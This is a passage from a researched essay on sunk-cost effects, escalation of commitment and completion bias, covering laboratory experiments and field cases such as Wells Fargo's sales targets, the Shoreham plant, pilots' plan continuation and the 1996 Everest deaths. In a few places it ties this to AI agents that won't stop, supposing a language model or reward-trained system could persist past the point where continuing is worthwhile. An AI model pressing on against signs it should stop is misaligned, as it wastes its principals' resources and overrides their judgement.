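These figures cover only money already spent. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) reviewed more than 35 years of research on what makes escalation more likely, and Roth and colleagues cite it for the point that sunk costs are only one cause of escalation. The average of 0.50 for sunk costs therefore doesn't measure how often people escalate or how much they lose by it.

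### Why people do it

Staw explains escalation as self-justification. People who give up on a project have to admit that starting it was wrong, whereas investing more lets them keep hoping to be proved right. If so, people who made the first decision should escalate more. Arkes and Blumer's aircraft answers are consistent with this, since 85 per cent of people would finish their own plane and 64 per cent would finish Acme's. But most people would still finish the plane when the original decision wasn't theirs. *The Interpersonal Sunk-Cost Effect* reports, from eight experiments with 6,076 participants, that people also respond to costs that somebody else has borne.

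Loss framing doesn't require anyone to feel responsible. The economist Richard Thaler derived it from the diminishing pain of further losses in prospect theory. Suppose a friend has a ticket to a football game and a blizzard begins. Let *V* be the pleasure of the game, *p* the price paid, *c* the cost of braving the snow in dollars, and *L(x)* the pain of losing *x* dollars. The friend goes if

V − L(c + p) > −L(p)

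The left side is the pleasure of the game minus the combined pain of the snow and the ticket price. The right side is the pain of having paid and stayed home. Suppose the pain of a loss is the square root of the amount lost, the snow is as bad as losing $9, and the pleasure of the game is 3. With a free ticket, going gives 3 − 3 = 0, the same as staying home. With a $16 ticket, staying home gives −4 and going gives 3 − 5 = −2. So the friend who paid drives through the blizzard, because the snow adds less pain for someone who is already $16 down.

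The argument depends on the friend still counting the $16 as a loss. Once he gets used to having spent it, he is in the same position as someone with a free ticket. This fits the way the effect fades for tickets, but it doesn't explain why the effect grew with delay in projects.

Arkes and Blumer prefer a simpler explanation, that people dislike being wasteful. It explains the frozen dinners better than self-justification does, since nobody needs to defend having paid $5 for a meal. It also predicts that people will sometimes refuse to spend money when doing so would make an earlier purchase look like a waste. In another question, the owner of a printing company has just spent $200,000 on either new trucks or a new press, and a bankrupt competitor then offers a far better press for $10,000. When the earlier purchase was trucks, 77 per cent of participants would take the offer, compared with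 53 per cent when it was a press. Buying the second press would also make the first look like a mistake, so this result fits self-justification too. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste* repeated three later studies by Arkes and reproduced the results of two. In one of those, participants rated avoiding waste as their most important reason.

People may also persist because it impresses others. Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021), in *Staying the course*, ran three experiments with 3,888 participants and found that people who escalate are trusted and trustworthy. An executive who abandons a failing project may save the company money but lose some of that trust. Reputation can't easily explain private choices, such as which dinner to eat alone at home, but it could matter a great deal in business decisions like the one Staw studied.

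Several of these explanations can apply at once, and the larger a project is, the more of them apply. This makes it hard to find the cause of a real case. A manager who funds a failing product may be protecting her pride, her reputation and the company's earlier spending.

### When persistence makes sense

Several writers argue that it is often sensible to take sunk costs into account. McAfee, Mialon and Mialon, as described earlier, argue that past spending carries information, affects reputation and uses up budgets. The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, adds that many supposed sunk-cost errors aren't errors, and that the convincing examples come from organisations, where psychology may not be the cause. Even Arkes and Blumer accept that some persistence is rational. The longer you have waited for a bus, the sooner it is likely to come, so you may be staying at the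 stop for that reason rather than because of the time already lost.

Holton, Niv and O'Reilly (2025), in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, give three further reasons for sticking to a goal. First, it saves mental effort. Somebody who decides in the morning to cook lasagne no longer has to consider every other recipe, and avoids the effort of switching between plans. Second, commitment protects a good decision from a passing temptation, such as a takeaway on the way home. Third, a concrete goal can supply motivation when the real benefit is distant. People may play football for their health and friendships, but during the game they are motivated by trying to score.

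If these reasons are right, people should become attached to a goal before they have invested anything in it. Holton and colleagues found this in an experiment where participants chose between two goals and learned the costs of each either before or after choosing. Both adults and children tended to stay with their choice when they learned the costs afterwards, although they had invested nothing in it. The responsible students in Staw's experiment had also made a choice, so his result may be partly due to choosing, not only to defending a failure. The theatre experiment doesn't have this problem because everyone in it had chosen to buy a ticket.

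Information, reputation and switching costs are poor explanations for the cleanest results. A random discount is very little evidence of a play's quality, and choosing which dinner to eat does not affect anyone's reputation. But in these cases the supposed mistake also does almost no harm. Nobody is worse off for eating the $5 dinner, and an extra evening at the theatre may well be pleasant. In the aircraft and investment cases, where a mistake would be expensive, the participants had reasonable grounds to continue. The experiments therefore provide much stronger evidence that past spending influences people than that it does serious harm.

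Holton and colleagues' account also has a difficulty, because they defend a general habit, and following a good habit can still lead to the wrong choice in a particular case. Another experiment they describe suggests how people limit the damage. As participants got closer to a goal, they paid less and less attention to better alternatives, but they still noticed when their own goal lost value. People who behave this way would be expected to cut the budget of a failing division, as Białek's participants did and Staw's did not, but they might miss a rival's better plane.

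### Mice, rats and people

Most of these explanations involve ideas that people could learn from one another, such as a strong dislike of waste or admiration for people who finish what they start. *Sensitivity to "Sunk Costs" in Mice, Rats, and Humans* (Sweis, Abram and colleagues, 2018) looked for the effect in animals that have no such culture. Mice and rats had a limited time to collect food from several sites, each with a countdown they could abandon at any point. People did a similar task in which they waited for video clips.

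All three species were more likely to stay the longer they had already waited, even when the time remaining was the same. Time spent deciding whether to begin a countdown had no such effect.

This could happen even if the rats gave no weight to the time they had already spent. A rat with five seconds left in a thirty-second countdown has already waited 25 seconds, whereas a rat with five seconds left in a ten-second countdown has waited only five. A mildly hungry rat would have left the longer countdown by then, so the rats that remain are keener than average and more likely to stay to the end. The finding about deciding time doesn't rule out this explanation, because a rat that hesitates before it starts may be less keen.

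If the effect in animals is real, its simplest form doesn't require culture. That is evidence against the view that people respond to sunk costs only because they were taught to, though culture could still strengthen the habit or supply excuses for it. The shared-data explanation for AI agents also remains possible, because people write about refusing to give up, whatever the origin of that tendency, and a language model can learn it from their writing. But the animal results make it more plausible that a system trained only on rewards, with no human text, could behave similarly.

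### What reduces escalation

If people escalate because they were responsible for the first decision, someone else should make the next one. Most of the earlier evidence came from students, so Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989) tested this advice in a working company and found conditional support for it. *Banking on Commitment* (McNamara, Moon and Bromiley, 2002) found that closer monitoring and a change of decision-maker both reduced escalation in commercial lending. However, some lenders avoided intervention by refusing to downgrade a risky borrower, and then committed more to that borrower.

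Past spending can also influence a new decision-maker, because people respond to other people's sunk costs as well as their own. It may help to leave past spending out of the handover and pass on only the next step's cost and likely result, though none of these studies tested that.

Teaching people about the fallacy seems to do little to prevent it. Arkes and Blumer put the ski-trip question to economics students who had covered sunk costs earlier that term, and 33 per cent chose the more expensive trip. Among psychology students who had never taken economics, the figure was 36 per cent. Repeated failure may work better. Armstrong and colleagues cite two studies in which people escalated at first but stopped after several failures in a row.

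Judging people on how they decide, rather than on how things turn out, was once a promising remedy for escalation. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* reports that Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2021) could not reproduce the effect, either by following the original procedure closely or by using a stronger version.

Some experiments, going back to the 1970s, support setting a limit in advance. People who plan to stop and think at a critical point are also less likely to stick with a failing course, including in games based on poker. At the outset, nobody has a loss to recover or a decision to defend. But a limit suits only tasks in which each failure makes success less likely. It would make the clerk with six folders to search give up just as her chances were improving.

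## Experiments on unfinished tasks and nearness to completion

In Arkes and Blumer's aircraft experiment, the plane with the sunk cost was also nearly complete. Conlon and Garland (1993), in *The Role of Project Completion Information in Resource Allocation Decisions*, pointed out that many sunk-cost scenarios have this problem, because a project that has consumed more money is usually also nearer its end. They described an exception, in which one research project has cost $12 million and is half finished, while another has cost $200,000 and is a month from completion. A manager should favour the first project if the motive is to justify past spending, and the second if it is to finish things.

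### Money spent and work left

Conlon and Garland asked 582 business students to imagine running a company with a $10 million budget for a material that would hide submarines from sonar. The students read how much the company had spent ($1 million, $5 million or $9 million), how complete the work was (10, 50 or 90 per cent), both or neither. All learned that a competitor was selling either a better or a worse product. They then gave the probability that they would approve the next $1 million.

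| Money spent | Progress not stated | 10% complete | 50% complete | 90% complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not stated | 60 | 63 | 66 | 73 |
| $1 million | 64 | 57 | 60 | 66 |
| $5 million | 69 | 58 | 71 | 76 |
| $9 million | 66 | 61 | 60 | 75 |

Students' average willingness to approve the money rose from 60 per cent when the project was 10 per cent complete to 72 per cent when it was 90 per cent complete. The amount already spent made no significant difference. The quality of the competitor's product mattered more than either, with willingness averaging 77 per cent when that product was worse and 54 per cent when it was better. Nearness to completion had about the same effect in both cases, so it made people more willing to fund healthy projects as well as threatened ones.

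The students also said how likely they were to approve all the money left in the budget. Those who had spent $9 million were far more willing than those who had spent $1 million (60 per cent against 37), but they were approving only $1 million rather than $9 million, so the difference may not be a sunk-cost effect.

Conlon and Garland removed this difference in a second experiment, with 226 students. They reused the aircraft scenario and, where they mentioned a budget, set it so that $9 million always remained. The average probability of approving the next $1 million was 58 per cent when the plane was 90 per cent complete and 40 per cent when it was 10 per cent complete. Neither past spending nor responsibility for the first investment had a detectable effect on any of the answers, although Conlon and Garland concede that a short written scenario probably made nobody feel very responsible.

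Conlon and Garland suggest that many apparent sunk-cost effects may be completion effects. People start out wanting to make money, but as the end approaches, finishing becomes the goal instead. Their results support this only in part. If people normally treat spending as a sign of progress, students who received no progress figure should have become keener to continue as spending rose. Their averages at $1 million, $5 million and $9 million were 64, 69 and 66, with no clear upward trend. Each average came from only 30 to 40 students, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, but it didn't reproduce the effect it set out to explain. Completion also can't explain the frozen dinners, because both dinners were equally ready to eat.

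Later studies also found a completion effect, but they differ on whether sunk costs matter too. *Too Close to Quit* (Garland and Conlon, 1998) found the completion effect among experienced bank managers, Chinese graduate students and advanced MBA students, with no sign of the usual sunk-cost effect. *Looking forward and looking back* (Moon, 2001) found that completion and sunk costs each had their own influence on commitment among 340 participants, and that the influence of sunk costs depended on how complete the project was. Moon's result fits the wider evidence better, since sunk costs also affect people when nothing is close to completion.

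*The Consequences of Completion* argues from three studies that nearness to completion also influences whether decision-makers conceal bad news about a project. If they conceal more as the end approaches, a supervisor would have the least reliable information when the people doing the work were most reluctant to stop.

### Whether finishing is a mistake

A preference for nearly finished projects can be sensible, because they usually cost less to complete. If a plane has cost $9 million so far and the remaining work costs the same per step, finishing it takes another $1 million if it is 90 per cent complete, but another $81 million if it is 10 per cent complete. Even someone with no bias towards completion would rather fund the nearly finished plane.

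The same arithmetic makes the missing sunk-cost effect harder to interpret. At 10 per cent complete, a plane project that has spent $1 million needs about $9 million more, while one that has spent $9 million needs about $81 million more. People who cared only about the future should therefore have been much less willing to continue the second project, but the students were about equally willing to continue either (40 per cent and 39 per cent). They may not have worked out the remaining cost, or the wish to justify the money already spent may have offset it. Conlon and Garland accept that some of their combinations were extreme and would suggest bad forecasting or mismanagement in a real company.

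To show a completion bias, an experimenter has to make people feel closer to the end without changing the effort and money still required, the chance of success or the reward. Marketing researchers found a simple way to do this with coffee shop loyalty cards.

### The goal gradient

In the 1930s the psychologist Clark Hull described the goal gradient, the tendency of an animal to run faster as it gets closer to its goal. Kivetz, Urminsky and Zheng (2006) found the same pattern in shoppers, who bought more often as they approached a reward that depended on their number of purchases. A draft of *Task Selection and Workload* (KC, Staats and colleagues, 2017) describes one comparison, in which some coffee-shop customers got a card that needed ten stamps for a free coffee and others got a card that needed twelve, with two stamps already on it. Both groups had to buy ten coffees, but customers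 with the two free stamps filled their cards faster.

One proposed explanation again uses prospect theory, with the goal as the reference point. Suppose the pain of being *x* stamps short is the square root of *x*. Moving from ten stamps short to nine reduces the pain by

√10 − √9 ≈ 0.16

and moving from one stamp short to none reduces it by

√1 − √0 = 1

The last stamp is therefore worth about six times as much as the first, so a customer should hurry more towards the end. This explanation fits better here than it did for the anagram answer sheets, because customers approach the reward one stamp at a time. But it doesn't explain the effect of the free stamps, since both groups started out needing ten more. People seem to respond to the progress they have already made as well as to the amount left.

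The coffee card results concern how quickly people pursue a reward that is still available and that they presumably want. Buying the next coffee a day earlier is different from refusing to abandon a failing project. To understand an AI agent that won't stop, we need to know whether a sense of progress keeps people going when continuing is no longer likely to be worthwhile.

*The Effect of Goal Distance on Goal Value and Escalation of Commitment* (Ting, 2009) tested this with a bingo cage. In each of up to 30 rounds, 186 undergraduates could spend points to draw balls until they found the single winning ball. Half of them started with ten balls in the cage. The others started with fifteen, but their first five draws were free. If the free draws failed, ten balls remained, and both groups then faced the same chances, prices and prizes. As with the free stamps, the group given free draws differed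 only in feeling further along.

A card showed the price of every draw in advance. The prize was 500 points. The first paid draw had a one-in-ten chance of winning, so it was worth 50 points, and it cost 38 points in one version and 15 in the other. Prices then rose faster than the chance of winning. The seventh paid draw was worth about what it cost, and every later draw was worth less than its price.

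In rounds that did not end with a lucky draw, participants who had received free draws then took an average of 5.3 paid draws, compared with 4.8 for the others. They were also more likely to continue past the seventh draw. The price of the earlier draws made no significant difference to whether participants continued past that point. This is fairly good evidence of a completion effect separate from sunk cost, because the next draw was equally poor value in both versions.

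Participants lost very little by making this mistake, though. The eighth draw returned on average about 98 per cent of the points spent on it, a loss of roughly three points when the prize was 500, and the points could not be exchanged for money. Both averages are below seven, which suggests that participants more often stopped too early than too late. The free draws may therefore have improved some decisions and made others worse. Ting also notes that participants with free draws won more often, so they may have been more willing to spend points because they had more of them.

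To deal with that objection, Ting ran another experiment in which 151 students solved word puzzles to win a coffee mug. The mix of easy and hard puzzles in the first part left three groups about 10, 12 and 20 answers short of the mug. In the second part, the groups persisted for about 17.5, 15.8 and 13.4 minutes respectively, after adjustment for their earlier scores. Students who were closer also drew a larger rectangle when asked to represent the mug on a screen, which Ting took as a sign that they valued it more. However, a student who needs ten more answers has a better chance of winning than one who needs twenty, and so has a better reason to keep trying, which makes this a less clean test of excessive persistence than the bingo experiment.

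### Interrupted tasks

In the 1920s, two psychologists in Kurt Lewin's Berlin laboratory studied what happens when people have to leave a task unfinished. Bluma Zeigarnik gave people a series of small tasks, interrupted them during some, and then unexpectedly asked which tasks they remembered. They recalled more of the interrupted tasks than the finished ones, a result now called the Zeigarnik effect. Maria Ovsiankina found that people tended to go back to an interrupted task when they had the chance, which is called the Ovsiankina effect.

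In their 2025 meta-analysis *Interruption, recall and resumption*, Ghibellini and Meier found a general tendency to resume interrupted tasks but no general advantage in remembering them.

Zeigarnik's own observations may partly explain why the memory effect is inconsistent. According to Simply Psychology, a reference website, it was strongest in ambitious participants and in those who saw an unfinished task as a personal failure, and weaker in those who were relieved to stop. Her tasks and interruptions also varied from person to person, which makes the experiment hard to repeat exactly.

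Better memory for a task wouldn't show that somebody persists with it too long. The urge to resume is more relevant to agents that keep going, and it suggests that people can want to finish something without a target or a payment. But going back to a harmless puzzle has almost no downside, and an interruption doesn't tell people that the task has become pointless. Testing for excessive persistence would require giving people a good reason to leave the task alone and seeing whether they resumed it anyway.

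### Easy patients in a busy emergency department

The wish to finish things can also influence which task people choose next. In *Task Selection and Workload* (2020), KC, Staats, Kouchaki and Gino studied six years of records from a hospital where emergency doctors picked their next patient from a queue. They found that doctors were more likely to choose easier cases when they were busier.

In the 2017 draft, KC and colleagues estimated the size of the effect from two years of data on more than 90,000 visits. They counted a patient as easy if the triage nurse had judged the condition less severe, which was true of 18 per cent of patients. Each additional patient already under a doctor's care raised the odds of choosing an easy patient by 18 per cent. A doctor with an 18 per cent chance of choosing an easy patient at one workload would have about a 21 per cent chance with one more patient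 and a 30 per cent chance with four more.

Taking easy cases first can be a reasonable way to handle a queue. Suppose one patient needs an hour with a doctor and another needs three. If the doctor treats the shorter case first, the patients leave after one hour and four hours, an average of 2.5. In the opposite order, they leave after three hours and four, an average of 3.5. Both orders take the doctor four hours. The gain in waiting time disappears as a justification if the longer case is also the more urgent.

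In the published study, doctors who favoured easy cases appeared to treat more patients per shift, but they got through less work once the researchers adjusted for the complexity of the cases. Treating easy cases also improved doctors' speed less than treating hard ones. We can't be sure that the choice of patients caused the poorer performance, because a doctor who struggles with difficult cases may both avoid them and work more slowly. The study also does not show anyone persisting with a failing task, since the doctors were choosing between patients who all needed treatment.

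The study's data need separate scrutiny because one of its authors is Francesca Gino, a former Harvard Business School professor. The Harvard Crimson reports that an 18-month investigation by the school found that she committed academic misconduct. A journal retracted one of her papers in 2021, and Fortune (2023) reported that *Psychological Science* had withdrawn two more at Harvard's request. The emergency-department paper had no retraction notice on its own journal's page in June 2026.

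Gino's three co-authors state that she did not help collect the hospital data, and Staats adds that she did not analyse or review them either. Their statements appear on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators record who handled the data in their joint papers. Gino was responsible for the paper's laboratory study, and the co-authors say they never had its raw data. The claim that people choose easy tasks because of fatigue and the sense of progress from finishing something comes from that study. The hospital records can support the finding that busy doctors chose easier patients, but the explanation depends on data that her co-authors could not check.

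## Field studies and accident reports of people who pressed on

Experimenters may not threaten participants with dismissal or put their lives at risk, so the evidence on how people behave under those conditions comes from regulators' orders, company records and accident reports. These records also cover supervisors, colleagues and real deadlines, which most of the experiments left out. But nobody randomly assigned the people in them to high or low targets, so causes are harder to identify.

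### Sales targets at Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo, the American bank mentioned earlier, tried to sell extra accounts and cards to its existing customers. The most detailed description of how it did this is the bank's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which its independent directors commissioned from a law firm. The firm held 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents.

Senior managers set a sales plan each year and passed it down to regions, branches and individual staff. Managers called it a "50/50" plan because they expected only half of the regions to meet it. Staff could check their progress every day, and the bank ranked its districts. It raised the daily targets each January for a campaign called Jump into January. In Los Angeles, district managers put on costumes and formed a gauntlet, and each ran through it to a whiteboard to report a sales figure.

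In early 2012, a banker had to make about nine qualifying sales a day to earn a $250 bonus for the quarter, eleven to earn $500 and thirteen to earn $800. Staff who fell short risked a scolding or a poor review, and some lost their jobs.

Some staff responded by opening accounts without the customer's consent. The bank had begun tracking whether customers put money into new accounts, as a check on the quality of its sales. At one point, a banker got credit for a new account only if it received at least $100, so some staff moved the money in from the customer's other accounts, which investigators called simulated funding. Others falsified customers' telephone numbers so that the bank couldn't reach them for a satisfaction survey. One branch manager's teenage daughter had 24 accounts.

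The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consent Order* (2016) cites Wells Fargo's own analysis of May 2011 to July 2015, which found that staff had opened 1,534,280 deposit accounts and applied for 565,443 credit cards that "may not have been authorized". The bureau's own finding was more cautious. It found that staff had opened hundreds of thousands of deposit accounts and submitted tens of thousands of card applications without authorisation. The bank dismissed roughly 5,300 employees for these practices between 2011 and September 2016. It agreed to pay $100 million to the bureau, $35 million to another federal regulator and $50 million to the City and County of Los Angeles, without admitting or denying the bureau's findings (Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, 2016). Dodd Frank Update's *OCC terminates 2016 Wells Fargo consent order over illegal sales practices* (2024) gives a later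 count of more than 3 million unauthorised accounts.

These totals don't show that the targets caused the misconduct. The directors' investigators also looked at how it changed over time.

| Quarter | Allegations of sales misconduct | Resulting dismissals and resignations |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2007 | 288 | 61 |
| Fourth quarter of 2013 | 1,469 | 447 |
| First quarter of 2016 | 958 | 162 |

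Although the bank's workforce changed a great deal over this period, allegations per employee nearly tripled between 2007 and the peak, and departures per employee quadrupled. The Wells Fargo directors connect the rise to sales goals that became harder to meet, and the later fall partly to slower growth in those goals. However, the peak came in the quarter when the *Los Angeles Times* exposed the practices, so some of the rise may reflect people looking harder. The bank also policed sales more closely afterwards, which could explain some of the fall.

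The January campaign provides better evidence because the figures don't depend on how many offenders the bank caught. In every year from 2008, customers put money into a smaller share of the accounts opened in January than in an average month. In January, mostly the same staff sold the same products but had a higher daily target. Customers may also have less money to deposit after Christmas, which could explain some of the difference.

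The lawyers also read 1,341 records of investigations that ended in dismissal or resignation. Employees often blamed sales pressure and seldom mentioned bonuses. This is weak evidence that a target can push people into misconduct even when no payment depends on meeting it. The records weren't a random sample, employees had a reason to blame their managers, and keeping one's job is also a reward.

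The records are more informative about supervisors. Investigated employees accused district managers of explicitly directing misconduct in only nine of the 1,341 cases. Branch managers were more often involved, and some only hinted. One employee said that when a manager remarked late in the day that the branch still needed a certain number of accounts, everyone understood what that meant. Staff who changed branches took the methods with them. The anagram experiments couldn't show misconduct spreading this way because participants decided alone whether to lie.

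Senior managers kept the sales plans even as regional leaders told them the goals were too high. Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the branches, had written in 2004 that rewarding staff for sales per day alone was "asking for trouble". According to one witness, she was later "scared to death" that ending the January campaign would damage sales for the whole year. When the chief executive learned that the bank was dismissing about 1 per cent of branch-banking staff a year for sales misconduct, he took this as good news about the other 99 per cent. The figure covered only the people the bank had caught, and the bank was dismissing a further 1 per cent each year. It had tried training, audits and dismissals since 2002, but did not announce the end of product sales goals in its branches until September 2016.

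The directors had their own reasons to blame management. In *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017), a critic called such investigations "independent" in name only and noted that this one appeared two weeks before a shareholders' meeting. Advisers had recommended that shareholders vote against all four directors who oversaw the investigation. According to *Report blames retail executive for Wells Fargo sales scandal* (Las Vegas Review-Journal, 2017), Tolstedt declined to be interviewed and her lawyers rejected the findings. The federal order independently supports the basic account of what branch staff did, but the account of which senior leaders were responsible relies much more on the directors.

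### The Shoreham nuclear plant

The Long Island Lighting Company, an electricity supplier in New York State, spent more than two decades on its nuclear plant at Shoreham. It announced the plant in 1966 with an estimated cost of $75 million. The plant eventually cost more than $5 billion and never began commercial operation. Ross and Staw (1993) studied the case in *Organizational Escalation and Exit* because almost all earlier research on escalation had concerned individuals rather than organizations.

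Molloy University's *L.I. How Did We Get Here?* gives the early estimates and the one for 1979, and the magazine Rain (1977) gives two from the years between. The final figure comes from Long Island Power Authority's *Shoreham Nuclear Plant Construction Completed*. The last column is calculated from the plant's planned capacity.

| Date of estimate | Estimated cost | Cost per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|
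| 1966 | $65 million | $120 |
| After the company enlarged the design | $217 million | $265 |
| 1976 | $969 million | $1,180 |
| 1977 | About $1.16 billion | $1,416 |
| 1979 | $1.5 billion | $1,830 |
| Final cost | Nearly $5.5 billion | $6,700 |

The larger design explains little of the increase in cost, because the cost per kilowatt also rose more than fiftyfold. Inflation explains somewhat more, but American consumer prices only about tripled between 1966 and 1984, when the company finished building the plant.

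A company can reach this point even if it ignores sunk costs at every step. In an invented example, a finished plant would be worth $1.5 billion, and engineers estimate that completing it will take another $500 million. The company continues because the plant would be worth more than the remaining cost. A year later, it has spent the money, and the engineers give the same estimate. This happens every year, and after ten years the company has spent $5 billion on a plant worth $1.5 billion. Its mistake was to keep believing the estimates after so many overruns. By 1977, according to Rain, the company building Shoreham was raising the plant's estimated cost almost every year.

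Ross and Staw found support for a model they had proposed in the 1980s, in which the causes of escalation change over time. At first, a project's expected returns matter most. When results disappoint, psychological and social causes such as self-justification become more important. By a later stage, the organisation has built its finances, staff and political alliances around the project, and these can keep it going even when individual managers have doubts.

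Shoreham's history fits that sequence. The company began with a forecast of growing demand and a technology that many people trusted. As costs rose, it repeatedly asked to raise its rates, according to News 12's *Power of the People*. Rumsey (2011) writes that the state regulator kept approving increases to keep the company afloat. In 1985, the regulator concluded that the company had incurred about a third of the plant's costs imprudently. By then, stopping would have threatened the company as well as its managers' reputations.

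The argument also moved from cost to safety. Public opinion turned after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. According to Long Island Press, the 1986 Chernobyl disaster and Hurricane Gloria also shaped the dispute. The dispute ended when the company agreed with the state's governor to give up the plant.

This political phase makes Shoreham a less clear example of escalation than its reputation suggests. Once the plant was built, the money had been spent, and the remaining question was whether the plant was worth running. If it was safe and cheap to run, stopping may have been the mistake. The American Nuclear Society's *Showdown at Shoreham* attributes the delays and overruns to changing regulations and organised opposition. If so, the company's early estimates might have been reasonable when it made them, but this doesn't explain the imprudent spending that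 the regulator found.

It is also unclear whose mistake it was. Gwern Branwen argues that public projects often continue because each coalition of politicians and officials benefits from keeping them alive. His example is Concorde, the supersonic airliner. The British government privately regarded it as a commercial disaster, but political and legal obstacles made it hard for either Britain or France to withdraw. People can waste a lot of someone else's money this way without misjudging their own interests. At Shoreham, much of the cost fell on electricity customers. An experiment in which one student invests imaginary money can't reproduce a situation where other people pay for the decision.

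### Pilots who continue an approach

Plan continuation error, as aviation researchers call it, is a kind of goal fixation in which a flight crew carries on with its original plan despite signs that the plan should change. For example, a crew with only minutes to decide may continue its approach to an airport as a thunderstorm moves over the runway.

Judith Orasanu and her colleagues at NASA reviewed 37 airline accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which investigators had found crew errors. When crews made a poor decision, it was most often to continue with the original plan. In *The Limits of Expertise* (2007), Dismukes, Berman and Loukopoulos found the same tendency in roughly half of 19 later accidents.

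Wiegmann, Goh and O'Hare (2002) concluded from a flight simulator study that pilots fly on into bad weather at least partly because they misread it. Pilots who were flying by sight met bad weather either early or late in a cross-country trip. Those who met it early flew further into it before turning away, and they judged the weather to be better than the other group did. If sunk cost had kept pilots going, those who met it late should have flown further, because they had already spent more time and fuel. More experienced pilots turned away sooner.

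The small-aircraft pilots in that experiment were in no danger. Rhoda and Pawlak (1999), at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, used radar and flight records to study how airline pilots dealt with storms near Dallas. Pilots were more likely to fly through a storm when they were close to the airport, more than 15 minutes late, flying after dark or following another aircraft. Closeness to the airport resembles the completion effect, and lateness is a form of target pressure. The study included flights that landed safely, so it avoids the main weakness of accident reviews.

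Each of these findings also has an innocent explanation. A crew close to the airport has fewer ways around a storm, and an aircraft ahead that gets through safely is evidence that the route is passable. But it is weak evidence if the crew ahead continued because another aircraft had got through before it. Each crew after the first may take reassurance from the one in front, and only the first had to judge the storm without it.

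The experiments on students don't rule out that people are careless only because the stakes are small. The aviation evidence counts against that, because pilots sometimes press on even at the risk of their own lives.

### The 1996 deaths on Everest

On 10 May 1996, two commercial expeditions led by the guides Rob Hall and Scott Fischer were climbing Mount Everest when a storm hit. Both leaders died. The management scholar D. Christopher Kayes made the disaster the central case of his book *Destructive Goal Pursuit* (2006). According to *Goals Gone Wild*, by Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues, Kayes argues that Hall and Fischer identified so closely with reaching the summit that they took fatal risks.

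Kayes lists six warning signs that a leader has become fixated on a goal. The leader defines the goal narrowly, links it with destiny, describes an idealised future, uses the goal to justify actions, faces public expectations and tries to save face. These signs add to the experiments on sunk costs because they concern how a leader talks to a group and how outsiders see both. For example, a guide may continue because a client has paid to reach the top, and the client may take this as a reason to continue too.

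The events of the day fit this account, but they also fit most of the other explanations, and a single case can't separate them. Hall's plan required climbers to turn back by early afternoon, but he was still near the summit after four o'clock with a client who had turned back just short of it the year before. The client had already paid a large fee and failed once, which is a sunk cost. He was also very close to the top, so completion bias could have played a part, and lack of oxygen impairs judgement.

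Three of Hall's clients turned back before noon and survived, which shows that turning back was possible for people who had invested as much as those who continued. Several of Fischer's clients also survived, even though they reached the summit after two o'clock, so the outcome depended heavily on luck and on help from others during the descent.

Ordóñez and colleagues also wrongly attribute all eight deaths to the decisions of the two leaders and describe the other six victims as the leaders' clients. Of those six, two were clients, one was a guide on Hall's team, and three belonged to an Indian expedition on the other side of the mountain.

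### The dispute over "Goals Gone Wild"

That error matters because the article relies heavily on such cases. Ordóñez and colleagues argued in 2009 that managers overuse goals and that researchers had neglected the side effects. They compared goals to prescription medicine and wrote a ten-question warning label for managers.

Several of the cases that Ordóñez and colleagues describe resemble the later scandal at Wells Fargo. In the early 1990s, the retailer Sears gave its car-repair staff a sales quota of $147 an hour, and they charged customers for unnecessary work. Its chairman admitted that the goals had created the conditions for what he called mistakes. Employees at Miniscribe, a disk-drive maker, shipped bricks instead of drives to meet their targets. Ordóñez and colleagues distinguish between using a wrongful method to reach a goal, as the Sears mechanics did, and falsely reporting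 success, as people did in the anagram experiments. Wells Fargo staff did both when they opened an account without the customer's consent and then made it look as if the customer had funded it.

Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news service, reports that advocates of goal setting objected to the paper's use of anecdotes, such as news stories, to support a claim about how widely managers over-prescribe goals. Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, whose review of goal-setting studies is discussed earlier, wrote a rebuttal arguing that organisations can't thrive without focusing on the results they want. Schweitzer answered that there was "mounting causal evidence" of harm, and that a few bad effects could be large enough to outweigh many good ones.

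The criticism of the anecdotes is largely right. Besides the error about Everest, Ordóñez and colleagues repeat a famous story about the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire in a collision. They write that Ford's executives compared the cost of a repair with the cost of lawsuits over Pinto fires and decided against the repair. In 1991, the legal scholar Gary Schwartz showed that Ford had prepared the document behind this story for a federal regulator, and that it estimated the costs and benefits of preventing fires when cars of any make rolled over. The Pinto may still have been unsafe because of a rushed deadline, but this document doesn't show how Ford decided about the repair.

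The article cites experiments as well as anecdotes. One is the 2004 anagram experiment. In another, by Staw and Boettger, students proofread a paragraph with errors in grammar and content. Students told to do their best were more likely to correct both kinds than students told to concentrate on one. Another study found that people with difficult goals for both quantity and quality sacrificed quality. These experiments support the claim that targets can draw attention away from whatever they leave out.

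The article doesn't measure how often serious harm occurs. Schweitzer's point about rare but large effects is arithmetically sound, but whether targets do more good than harm depends on that frequency. Suppose targets add $1 million to profits at each of 100 companies, and one of those companies has a scandal that costs $185 million, the sum of Wells Fargo's penalties in 2016. Together, the companies lose $85 million. If only one company in 300 has such a scandal, the 300 companies together gain $115 million. Neither side had the figures to tell which case is closer to the truth, and profit leaves out some of the harm to customers.

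The evidence therefore supports Ordóñez and colleagues' claim that targets can cause misconduct. It also supports Locke and Latham's objection that a list of scandals can't show that managers use too many targets. Latham and Locke had also suggested in 2006 that companies could deal with cheating through controls and by dismissing offenders, however much money they brought in. Ordóñez and colleagues thought this too optimistic, and Wells Fargo has since provided some evidence for their view. The bank dismissed thousands of people while keeping its targets, and the misconduct continued for years. A defender of goal setting could fairly reply that the bank's controls were weak and that its leaders set a poor example. But pressure to meet targets may also make a company reluctant to build strong controls. The bank's managers were reluctant because they worried that stricter quality standards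 would reduce sales.

### What the records leave out

The available cases of people pressing on are mostly failures, because people write books about expeditions that end in disaster and commission inquiries into banks that defraud their customers. A climber who ignored the turnaround time and returned safely may be praised for determination in the same history books.

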